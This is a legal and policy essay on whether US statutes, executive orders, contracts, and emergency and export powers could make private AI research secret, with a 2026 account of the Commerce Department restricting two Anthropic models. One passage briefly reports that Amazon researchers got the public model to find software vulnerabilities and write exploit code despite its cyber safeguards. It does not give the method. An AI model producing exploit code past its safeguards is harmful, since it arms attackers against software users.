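This distinction is sensible as policy, but it's hard to find in the statute. Whether information is Restricted Data depends on its subject, so a document about bomb design still qualifies when it's locked in a safe. A filter affects whether the company communicates the information, but it doesn't change what the weights contain. On a strict reading, a developer might be holding Restricted Data on its servers without knowing it. Engineers also can't usually identify a separate set of weights that holds one subject, so an order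 to protect only the nuclear part of a model would be hard to obey.

Even on the broadest plausible reading, the act does not make a model's general ability Restricted Data, because it covers data concerning nuclear weapons and nuclear material. Skill in physics or programming is not data about a bomb, even if it would help someone design one. Phillips's education in physics could not be Restricted Data, even though his paper could. The method that made the model better at reasoning isn't Restricted Data either, since it contains no nuclear fact and is closest to the mathematics and engineering that the regulations presume to be open. If the developer managed to remove the nuclear information, the act would not apply to what was left. The act also doesn't cover instructions for making a virus or breaking into a computer network, which worry AI companies at least as much.

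A developer still can't easily tell whether a model's answer is Restricted Data, because someone with a clearance has to compare it with guidance that may itself be classified. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds and a clear procedure for testing models. They point out that private conversations with officials might work for a few large companies but not for smaller ones. They also doubt whether restricting information is the right approach at all if ordinary people get models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets.

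### How an invention secrecy order works

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, a patent application can lead to a secrecy order. Suppose an engineer with no government funding applies to patent a paint that absorbs radar. The Patent Office screens all new applications for sensitive technology. If it thinks that disclosing the paint might harm national security, it lets defence agencies inspect the application. If one of them concludes that disclosure would be harmful, it notifies the Patent Office, which must issue a secrecy order. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency's opinion is enough to require an order, and the Patent Office doesn't have to assess the risk first. The Federation of American Scientists noted that the government hadn't released its criteria, so outsiders can't tell how widely it applies the law.

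The order stops the Patent Office from publishing the application or granting the patent, and forbids the engineer to disclose the invention without permission. If he discloses it anyway, he can lose his right to a patent and go to prison for up to two years. He can't avoid the order by filing in another country first, because an inventor needs a licence to file abroad for an invention made in the United States, at least until six months after filing at home.

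An order lasts for up to a year. An agency can have it renewed a year at a time, without limit, by declaring that the national interest still requires secrecy. In wartime, orders continue without renewal until a year after the fighting ends. The engineer can ask the Patent Office to withdraw the order and, if it refuses, appeal to the secretary of commerce. The statute doesn't provide an independent panel to hear the appeal.

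Section 183 lets an inventor under a secrecy order claim compensation. He can apply once the Patent Office tells him that his invention would qualify for a patent if not for the order. He may claim for the damage the order has caused, for any use the government has made of the invention as a result of his application, or for both. If he and the agency can't agree, the agency can pay him up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and he can sue for whatever more he believes he is owed. He still has to prove his loss, which is difficult for a product he has never been allowed to sell.

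According to the Federation of American Scientists, 5,792 secrecy orders were in effect at the end of September 2018, the most since 1993. The government had imposed 85 new orders in the previous 12 months and withdrawn 77. The Patent Office said it had no record of a patent on any of the inventions it had released from secrecy that year. Of the new orders, 43 were on private inventors, who were neither government employees nor contractors. These figures are eight years old, but they suggest that the law regularly affects a small number of private inventors.

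### The 1978 orders on cryptography

Two secrecy orders in April 1978 show how the process can go wrong. One covered a device for encrypting computer data, which George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent. The other covered the Phasorphone, a cheap scrambler for keeping telephone and radio conversations private, which Carl Nicolai and a few other inventors in the Seattle area had applied to patent. The NSA prompted both orders, though neither Davida nor Nicolai's group was working on a secret government project.

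Both men went to the press, and Davida's chancellor also protested. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA at the time, later acknowledged that Davida's order had been a mistake.

It's encouraging that the government corrected itself within months, but publicity seems to have helped much more than the formal appeal. Davida could also draw on a university's support and argue for academic freedom. An inventor who obeyed quietly, or whose invention was harder to explain to a newspaper, might have waited much longer. The cases also show how hard it is for officials to judge a technology with both private and military uses. Cheap encryption made the NSA's job harder, but businesses and ordinary people needed it.

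The government has also considered using secrecy orders for commercial reasons. At the request of Congress, the Patent Office once asked for public comments on whether it should withhold patents that could harm "economic security". The Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”* objected that this could conceivably cover every new invention, and that inventors could judge the value of their work better than officials could. The same problem would arise with AI, where a method that cuts training costs may be commercially valuable long before anyone knows whether it has military uses.

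### A method that nobody patents

The Invention Secrecy Act has a much larger gap. Suppose an AI laboratory with no government contract finds a change to its training recipe that halves the cost of making a frontier model. If the laboratory tells thirty employees, has them sign confidentiality agreements, and files no patent application, the Act does not cover the discovery.

If the laboratory doesn't file a patent application, the Patent Office has nothing to screen, and no defence agency sees the method and can ask for a secrecy order. Even if the NSA learned about the method in some other way, it couldn't get an order, because the Patent Office can only act on an application. The Invention Secrecy Act therefore doesn't stop the laboratory from using the method, licensing it to another company or publishing it.

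A rival might discover the same method, apply for a patent and receive a secrecy order. The order would forbid the rival, and anyone else who knew about the order, to disclose the invention without permission. The first laboratory would not know about the order and could carry on as before.

AI companies apply for some patents, but they have good reasons to keep their best methods out of them. A patent normally requires the owner to explain the invention to competitors, and it's hard to prove that a competitor privately used a particular training method. American patent law also excludes mathematical formulas as such. If the government began issuing many secrecy orders on AI, companies would have another reason not to file. The cryptography research that the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause in late 2026 is in the same field as the 1978 cases, but none of the reports mentions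 a patent application, and without one the agency could only ask for a pause.

The Atomic Energy Act partly addresses this problem. Anyone who makes an invention useful in producing or using nuclear material or atomic energy must either describe it in a patent application or report it to the government within 180 days of having reason to think it useful. Neither statute imposes a comparable duty for AI methods.

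### What Congress would have to write

Mark and Scher conclude that agencies would need new legislation before they could run a scheme for classifying AI research. Congress couldn't simply replace the word "atomic" with "artificial intelligence" in the 1954 act. To copy either statute, it would have to settle at least six things:

1. It would need to define the subject. Nuclear law refers to weapons and particular materials, which are fairly easy to identify. "All data concerning the training of frontier models" would cover university textbooks and a good part of ordinary computer science.

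2. It would have to decide what to do about information that is already public. The 1946 act followed a secret project, whereas AI researchers have published for decades. A born-secret rule without an exemption for existing work would make thousands of people holders of secret information overnight.

3. Some agency would have to decide what stays secret, and do it quickly. The Department of Energy gives itself up to 90 days to classify a new piece of nuclear information when its guides don't cover it, and it reviews those guides at least every five years. At the rate of improvement that Aschenbrenner assumed, the best AI methods would become about 300 times more efficient in five years. Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary administrative procedure is too slow for AI.

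4. Companies would need permission to go on using their own discoveries. The Department of Energy can grant private firms permits for access to Restricted Data. An AI law would need something similar for whole research departments, or the first effect of classifying a method would be to stop the people who invented it from working on it.

5. If Congress preferred case-by-case orders, it would have to replace the patent application with another trigger. The obvious one is a duty to report certain methods to the government. That would gather the most valuable AI secrets in one place, where spies would look for them.

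6. Congress would also have to set a rule for compensation. Section 183 depends on an invention that would otherwise have received a patent. Much of a training recipe wouldn't qualify for one, so a court would need some other way to value it, perhaps from the computing costs that the method saves.

Congress would also have to specify how a secrecy act would affect state laws. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already prevent states from regulating nuclear information in AI models, because it contains no clause preserving state law. Their example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, including mass deaths from nuclear weapons. A federal AI secrecy act without such a clause could unintentionally override state safety rules.

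## Whether the President can classify private AI work, and how contracts change the answer

Congress has not passed a secrecy act for AI, so a President who wanted to classify a company's training methods today would have to start with the ordinary classification system. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* points out, that system rests almost entirely on executive orders, with nuclear information as the main exception. A President can rewrite an executive order without Congress. But the current order doesn't reach most private work, and it's doubtful that a broader one could bind people who have no tie to the government. Companies that take classified contracts can be bound because they agree to the secrecy.

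### The ownership test

Section 1.1 of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets four conditions for original classification. An authorised official must make the decision. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must fall under one of eight subjects. It must also be "owned by" the United States government, "produced by or for" it, or under its "control".

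The list of subjects would exclude very little frontier AI work, because it includes cryptology, the vulnerabilities and capabilities of systems, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security. The ownership test is therefore the main protection for a private company. This test is part of the order's definition of "information", so a private laboratory's unpublished method doesn't count as "information" under the order.

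Ownership is the simplest part of the test. The government owns the files it buys outright and most of what its employees write at work. A licence to use a model doesn't make the government its owner, and neither does a shareholding in its developer. The government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but Intel still owns its chip designs.

"Produced by or for" covers work by government staff and work that the government commissions. The government can classify commissioned work even if the contractor keeps legal title to it. It's less clear how broadly "for" applies. A company that builds a model for the public and later sells access to the Pentagon did not produce the model for the Pentagon. But if the Pentagon had paid half the training costs of a model that the company also planned to sell, lawyers could argue either way, and the order doesn't specify what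 share of funding would be enough.

"Control" leaves the most room for argument, because in everyday speech the government controls anything it can forbid. The order doesn't define the word, but the directive that implements it does. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting and Definitions* reproduces the definition: control is the authority of "the agency that originates information", or of its successor, to regulate access to that information. An agency that only receives a company's file didn't originate it, so the agency doesn't control the file on this definition.

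The CIA defines control differently for requests for its own records. In the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*, control means ownership, or the authority under a federal statute or privilege to regulate access. An official who wanted to reach private work would probably prefer this definition, because a statute restricting access to AI models might count as control. But the definition applies only to the CIA's handling of records, and the official would still need a statute.

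Section 1.7 of the order also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research information "not clearly related to the national security". This protection is limited because the order doesn't define "basic", and officials may still classify basic research that is clearly related to national security if it meets the other conditions. A proof about why neural networks learn would probably be protected from classification, but an official who believed that AI would decide future wars might argue that any cheaper way of training a model was clearly related to national security.

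A company would also have trouble enforcing these limits, because the order states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. Judges do apply the order's conditions when someone sues for the release of government records. But a company challenging the classification of its own research would probably need another legal ground, such as the Constitution.

The ownership test is still in force, as far as the public record shows. In *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026), the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, named Executive Order 13526 as the source of the rules. No later order appears to have changed the test. Its wording predates Executive Order 13526, since President Clinton used the same words in *Executive Order 12958* in 1995 and President George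 W. Bush kept them when he amended that order in 2003.

### Four versions of one model

Suppose a company trains a model with its investors' money and sells access to the public. The government didn't commission or create the model and doesn't own it. An official couldn't classify its weights or training recipe under the order, even if the government were the company's largest customer. This would be true however dangerous the model was, because the order treats danger as a separate condition from the government's role in producing or owning the information.

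Now suppose the company lets an agency test the model before release, as Executive Order 14409 encourages. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the final order sets 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, and extends that access to certain operators of critical infrastructure. The White House assigned the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop the classified tests with other departments. The government writes these tests and records the results, so it can classify both. The model's weights stay unclassified even if the agency holds a copy for a month, because the agency didn't originate them.

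The test results could still cause the company trouble. Suppose the NSA tells a few cleared employees that the model can exploit a secret weakness in a military radio, and the company wants to train the model not to do this. Training examples that described the weakness would be classified, because the order's definition of derivative classification includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. The retrained model might be classified too, if anyone could recover the weakness from it. The company would do better to ask for an unclassified instruction to make the model worse at attacking radios in general.

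The third version is a copy that the company fine-tunes for an agency by training it further on examples of the agency's work. The agency commissioned this copy, so the company produced it for the government, and the agency can classify it if disclosure would damage national security. However, nearly everything in the copy came from the commercial model. Engineers can sometimes store the fine-tuning as a small separate file that they add to the original weights, and the agency could then classify only that file. The order already encourages a similar approach to documents, in which officials put a small classified portion in an addendum whenever practicable. If the fine-tuning altered all the weights slightly, the agency would probably have to classify the whole copy. The commercial original would remain unclassified, since it contains nothing from the agency.

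In the fourth version, the company trains the model on classified data. Classifying the weights requires no new decision, because derivative classification applies to any new material that contains or reveals classified information. The order requires whoever marks such material to list the sources and carry over the latest declassification date among them. Listing the sources is easy for a memo that draws on three reports, but a model trained on a million reports would need a list of a million sources.

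It's also hard to tell how much of the data the weights reveal. A model may memorise some passages word for word and keep only vague patterns from others, and no test can reliably show that nothing can be extracted. Under the order, officials shouldn't classify information if they have significant doubt about the need. An agency would still have good reason to treat all the weights as classified, because releasing them could not be undone. Training another model on this model's outputs would raise the same problem.

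### Whether a President could drop the test

No statute protects the ownership condition, so a President could remove it by signing a new order. Lauren Harper, who wrote the Knight First Amendment Institute article, wants Congress to set classification standards by law because she thinks officials classify far too much. If such a law included the ownership condition, a President could no longer remove it by order.

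A President might not need a new order. The existing order lets the attorney general interpret its terms when an agency head or the director of ISOO asks, and an interpretation could define "control" much more broadly. ISOO could also propose a new definition in its directive. Either change would attract less attention than an order announcing that the government could now classify private research.

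But broadening the test would only change what officials may mark as classified. The order's sanctions, such as a reprimand or loss of access to classified information, apply to government employees and the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees. If officials notified a company with no such tie that its training method was now Secret, nothing in the order would punish the company for publishing the method. Criminal statutes might apply, but a President can't rewrite their conditions. To impose a general duty of silence on private researchers, a President would need either authority from Congress or a constitutional power to command them directly.

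The strongest precedent for such a power is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. Thomas Egan had lost his job at a submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance. The court held, five to three, that a civil service board could not review the merits of that denial. It said that the President's authority to classify information and control access to it comes mainly from his constitutional role as commander in chief and "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant".

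*Egan* is strong authority for the President's control of government secrets, but rather weak authority for taking control of anyone else's. Although the sentence, read alone, seems to support classifying any information that bears on national security, Egan himself wanted a government job that involved the government's own secrets, and the court had no reason to consider information that a private person had produced. The court also said that courts are reluctant to intrude on the executive in national security "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise", so even under *Egan*, Congress can set limits.

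*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is closer to the AI case because it concerned private industry. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He argued that the army needed steel and that his powers as commander in chief allowed the seizure. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three. Congress hadn't authorised the seizure and had rejected a similar power when it debated a labour law in 1947.

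Courts now mostly assess presidential power using Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer (1952). Jackson wrote that a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An order classifying private AI research would fall into the second or third category. A challenger would argue for the third, because Congress has passed two carefully limited statutes that make private information secret, one for nuclear data and one for patent applications. This suggests that Congress sees the power as its own to grant.

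The government could reply that neither statute forbids secrecy on other subjects, and that Congress has for decades accepted a classification system based on executive orders. Judges often treat such acceptance as permission. But Congress accepted a system for the government's own information. The ownership test has been part of that system for the past three decades, so a President who wants to abandon the test would find it harder to rely on Congress's acceptance.

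Mark and Scher rely on a newer rule, the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance to point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court used it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to reject an environmental rule that would have shifted much of the country's electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher say that AI regulation obviously qualifies as a major question, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They add that, since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

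They conclude that Congress would have to give an agency an "explicit and unambiguous grant of authority" before it could classify AI research. The statute wouldn't have to mention research classification by name, but it would have to make clear that the agency's powers included it. They doubt that older statutes such as the Defense Production Act meet that standard.

The conclusion seems right, although the doctrine limits only claims about what a statute allows. If a President relied on the Constitution alone, *Youngstown* would be the main obstacle. The justices also disagree about how strictly the doctrine applies to national security. But together the two lines of cases cover both kinds of authority the government could cite, so a general order classifying private research would probably lose in court.

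A court ruling against the government may come too late to help the company. A judge could take weeks or months to decide, and judges are cautious about overriding the government when it says lives are at stake. A company that depends on federal contracts and export licences might also comply without suing, or even do more than the government asked, as Anthropic did when it switched off two models for everyone in June 2026. A President with a weak legal claim could therefore keep a good deal of private AI work secret, at least for a while.

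### How a contract makes work classified

A classified contract avoids most of this argument because the company agrees to its terms. Suppose the Air Force wants an AI company to build a model that plans missions. An agency must first sponsor the company for a facility clearance, since the company can't apply for one itself. Investigators look at the company's owners and directors and check for foreign ownership or influence. Senior managers also need personal clearances. An AI company with large foreign investors might have to keep them away from the classified work, for instance by putting the work in a separate subsidiary with its own American directors.

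The contract contains a security clause that requires the company to follow the industrial security rules, a federal regulation on guarding classified material outside government. The rules cover many areas, including storage, computer networks, visitors and the reporting of suspicious contacts. The contract comes with DD Form 254, on which the agency states the highest level of classified information the work will involve, where the company may do the work, and which classification guides apply. The form usually also requires the company to get approval before saying anything publicly about the project.

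Company staff then do most of the classifying by checking what they write against the guides. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, agencies reported 58,501 original classification decisions in 2017 and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 for each original decision. ISOO hasn't published totals since then because the agencies' data were so poor. The 2017 figures are probably inexact, but they give some idea of how many derivative decisions can follow from one original decision once a project is inside the classification system.

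The company therefore depends heavily on the quality of the guide. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that, according to an August 2026 Air Force notice, hundreds of officials were using outdated programs to classify material, with high error rates and frequent overclassification. In October the Pentagon ordered a pilot of AI tools to help with the task. A guide written for aircraft might list a plane's maximum range as Secret without helping an engineer decide whether a model that has learned to estimate that range is Secret as well.

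A contractor that thinks an agency has classified something wrongly can challenge the decision under the order, then appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. ISOO reported in August 2026 that the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, more than half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. Most AI models would be obsolete before the panel reached their case. The August reforms are meant to speed up appeals by deciding similar ones together and sending some back to the agencies.

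Under the order, each employee must also personally sign a nondisclosure agreement with the government before seeing classified information. The standard agreement binds the signer for life unless the government releases her, and it lets the government claim any money she earns by disclosing classified information. People who handle intelligence from especially sensitive sources sign another agreement, which requires them to submit writing that might draw on that intelligence for review before they publish it.

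*Snepp v. United States* shows how strictly courts enforce such agreements. Frank Snepp, a CIA officer, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the fall of Saigon, without submitting it for review. The government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information, but in 1980 the Supreme Court still ruled against Snepp, six to three and without oral argument. It held that he had broken a duty of trust by skipping the review and had to hand over all his profits from the book.

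Likewise, an AI researcher who had agreed to prepublication review could lose any income from an essay about her classified work if she posted it without submitting it, even if every fact in it was unclassified. *Snepp* isn't a perfect match, because Snepp was a government officer in a position of unusual trust and his agreement covered everything about the CIA. Most contractors' agreements are narrower. But a researcher who signs one makes her promise directly to the government, and it still applies if she leaves the company.

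A President can also change contractors' duties by order, without new legislation. On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed an order requiring contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work for the executive branch, and to follow its instructions on what to withhold. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026), a company that refuses could lose its contract or be barred from future ones. The order concerns executive privilege and doesn't classify anything, but a President could use the same method to demand secrecy about private AI research from companies with government contracts. A company with few contracts could refuse and give them up to keep its freedom to publish.

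### The contractor's earlier work

Signing a classified contract doesn't make a company's earlier private work secret. Under long-standing industrial security rules, the government can classify information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract only if it includes classified information the contractor had already received, or if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it. A training method that a laboratory worked out in March therefore stays private when the laboratory takes a Pentagon contract in June. The laboratory can use the method on the classified project and keep using it in its commercial models.

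Under Executive Order 13526, an agency can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. This gives a private company more protection than KMS Fusion had under nuclear law, when the Atomic Energy Commission treated its privately funded work as Restricted Data because of its subject.

New discoveries are harder to separate. Suppose an engineer on the Pentagon project finds a change to the training method that makes any model 20 per cent cheaper to train. Because the discovery came from government work, the agency could try to classify it. If it succeeded, the company couldn't use the change in its public products. If a colleague on the commercial side had found the change a week earlier, the company would have owned it without that restriction.

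The company therefore has good reasons to do its general research on the commercial side and limit its government work to adapting finished models. It would also want separate teams and dated records of who discovered what. But if the teams are separate, the cleared engineers, who may be among the company's best, can't freely discuss their work with everyone else. An engineer who returns to commercial work can't forget what she learned, and it may be impossible to tell whether her next idea came from the classified project.

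The order also requires contractors to protect any information they originate that they believe should be classified, and to send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The ownership test still applies, so the agency should decline to classify purely private work. But a company that sends in a discovery out of caution gives officials a chance to argue that the discovery grew out of government work.

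### Models on classified systems

The government already runs commercial models in classified settings without classifying the commercial products. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the country's three nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network, which can't connect to OpenAI's servers, so the model's weights had to be on the machine.

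The transfer changed how people must handle that copy. Security rules generally treat a storage device in a classified computer as classified at the computer's level, so Los Alamos staff can't take the drives home. The scientists' questions and the model's answers may be classified too. But the copy on OpenAI's own servers kept its former status, because running a model doesn't add the scientists' questions to its weights. OpenAI presumably still owns the weights, since the public announcements described an installation for the laboratories' use and didn't mention a sale. If the laboratories trained the model on weapons data, the new weights could contain Restricted Data, in which case the Atomic Energy Act would govern them instead of the order.

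The Pentagon has made similar arrangements on a larger scale. In May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov. The Decoder reported that the military had used such models to analyse targets in Iran. These models processed classified material to answer questions about it but weren't trained on it.

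The plan to train models on classified data would go further, because the companies would put surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the weights. According to The Decoder, which relayed an account in MIT Technology Review, earlier contracts had covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data. The Pentagon planned to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models performed. Company staff with clearances would see the classified data only in rare cases, so an engineer might have to fix a model without seeing the examples it got wrong.

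The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, but the report doesn't say who would own the resulting weights. Ordinary defence contracts often let the contractor keep ownership of software and give the government a licence, which is broader when the government has paid for the development. If the Pentagon followed that practice, a company could own a set of weights that it was forbidden to sell, publish or even copy onto its own servers. If the Pentagon owned the weights instead, it might still need the company's permission to use the commercial model inside them. The government could classify the weights in either case, because the company would have produced them for the government and they would contain government secrets.

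## Emergency, production and export powers as substitutes for classification

Ordinary classification mostly does not apply to a company that takes no government money or classified contracts. But Congress has given the President other powers over private business, including powers to direct production, restrict dealings with foreigners in an emergency, and control exports. Officials who want secrecy might try to use these instead. The Commerce Department came close to doing so in June 2026, when it used export law to keep foreign nationals from accessing two new Anthropic models.

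### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the armed forces could get steel and other goods ahead of civilian customers. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

Under the act, the government can put a priority rating on an order. Suppose the Air Force orders 10,000 chips from a manufacturer that has promised its whole output to AI companies. If the order is rated, the manufacturer must accept it and fill it first, and the act protects the company from lawsuits by the customers who have to wait.

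The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities, for instance by making a cloud provider reserve computing power for defence work. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

The act also lets the government demand reports and inspect a company's records. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. Companies that used more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model had to report to the Commerce Department on the training, their protection of the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. After the Anthropic episode, Just Security's *The Mythos Recall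 and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* pointed out that he had given up a tool for finding the kind of risk his administration was now reacting to.

The reporting scheme created very little secrecy. The act restricts what officials may publish when a company gives them information in confidence, but the company can still publish that information.

### The Pentagon's threat to compel Anthropic

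In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Within days Hegseth did nearly the opposite and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Judge Rita Lin pointed out the contradiction when she blocked that designation in August, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Forcing Anthropic to supply its technology would have treated the company as essential to national security. A month later, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a different statute. Neither ruling settled whether Hegseth could have compelled Anthropic to supply its technology, since he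 doesn't seem to have issued an order.

The Pentagon could probably have used a priority order to get Claude on Anthropic's usual terms, but it would have had more trouble getting Claude without the limits. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject such an order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. However, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the appeals court found Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude itself. That finding hurt Anthropic in the exclusion case, but it would help the company argue that a Claude without restrictions is a different product.

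### Supply and silence

In either case, Hegseth wanted Anthropic to deliver more, and the act is designed for that. It covers what a company supplies, who gets it first and what the company must tell the government. It doesn't forbid a supplier from describing its own product. A steel mill with a rated order for armour plate can still publish how it makes steel, unless a contract or another law forbids it.

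The act is also a poor fit for information because it was designed for scarce goods. If the Air Force takes a chip, an AI company can't use it, but the Air Force and the public can use the same training recipe at once. The government can therefore get the recipe without stopping its owner from sharing it.

The best argument that production powers can impose secrecy is that the government could attach it to an order for a model. The Pentagon could place a rated order for a model trained on classified data and include its usual security clause. The company would then be producing the model for the government, so officials could classify it under Executive Order 13526. They could also allocate so much of the company's computing power to the project that little was left for commercial research.

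This might bring a reluctant company's future work under secrecy, but it has large gaps. The power to prioritise contracts expressly excludes employment contracts, so a researcher who refused to sign a nondisclosure agreement could resign. Methods the company had already developed would remain private. Mark and Scher doubt that Congress meant a statute about industrial supply to authorise this, and a court might too. So the act could help the government start a secret project, but it could do little about what private researchers already know.

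### Emergency economic powers and the information exemption

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most American sanctions. Once the President declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest. He could probably use the Act to forbid American companies to rent computing power to a particular Chinese developer. It would be much harder to use against a conversation between two American researchers, which may involve no foreign interest.

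In February 2026 the Supreme Court held, six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act's power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, describes the major questions doctrine as central to the decision, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. The act doesn't mention tariffs, but it explicitly lets the President block transactions, so the ruling would be a weak objection to sanctions on a foreign AI customer. It would be a stronger objection if the President claimed that "regulate" covered secrecy for research inside the United States.

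AI companies get more help from the Berman Amendment, an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994. It bars the President from using the act to restrict, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The statute's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs.

Courts have read the exemption both broadly and narrowly. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, Carl Nichols, stopped the first Trump administration from banning downloads of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government said it was regulating business transactions, but Nichols found that the ban at least indirectly restricted the videos and messages users exchanged. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), by contrast, an appeals court upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold planning software to Iranian companies. The court accepted a Treasury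 rule that limits the exemption to material that is already finished when the parties make their deal.

That rule gives odd results for AI. A finished paper about a training method would be exempt, but a chatbot's answer might not be, because it doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. The model's weights exist beforehand, but no court seems to have decided whether a file of numbers that works as a machine is "informational". The Treasury rule may not last, because the court in *Amirnazmi* deferred to the agency's reading, and judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves since *Loper Bright*.

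The exemption excludes disclosures that the espionage statutes forbid and some information that export control law restricts. Even so, emergency powers are a bad way to keep finished scientific results secret, and those results are probably the part of AI that advocates of secrecy most want to protect.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive passed the findings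 to the treasury secretary, according to Rasser.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that required it to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The term covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included some of Anthropic's employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and imposed the requirement "until further notice", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* in The Straits Times. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening.

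Lutnick cited laws meant to keep technology from hostile military intelligence services, but he didn't explain why these two models were a danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the concern was a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, for which it had received only verbal evidence. David Sacks gave a different account, saying the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable and the company had refused.

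In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could in principle check it, while the government published nothing comparable.

### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a specified activity. Before June, the department had used such letters mainly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. For this letter, it cited a rule on exports to foreign military intelligence and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. It had never applied export controls to the use of an AI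 model.

The order depended partly on the deemed-export rule, which covers releases to foreign nationals inside the United States. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analysed the order three days later in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), before Bloomberg published the letter. He called the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but thought its strength depended on exactly what the government was controlling.

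He thought a control on the weights would fit export law best, because the weights are the technology itself. But Fable's customers never received the weights, so such a control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some it needed to fix the safeguards. The government could also argue that particular answers were controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But that wouldn't obviously justify cutting off every foreign customer, since most were asking about other things. A ban on all use was the hardest to justify, because export rules hadn't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet.

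The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three contrary advisory opinions from the department itself, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. They treated remote access to software as outside export control if the customer didn't receive the technology or source code. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

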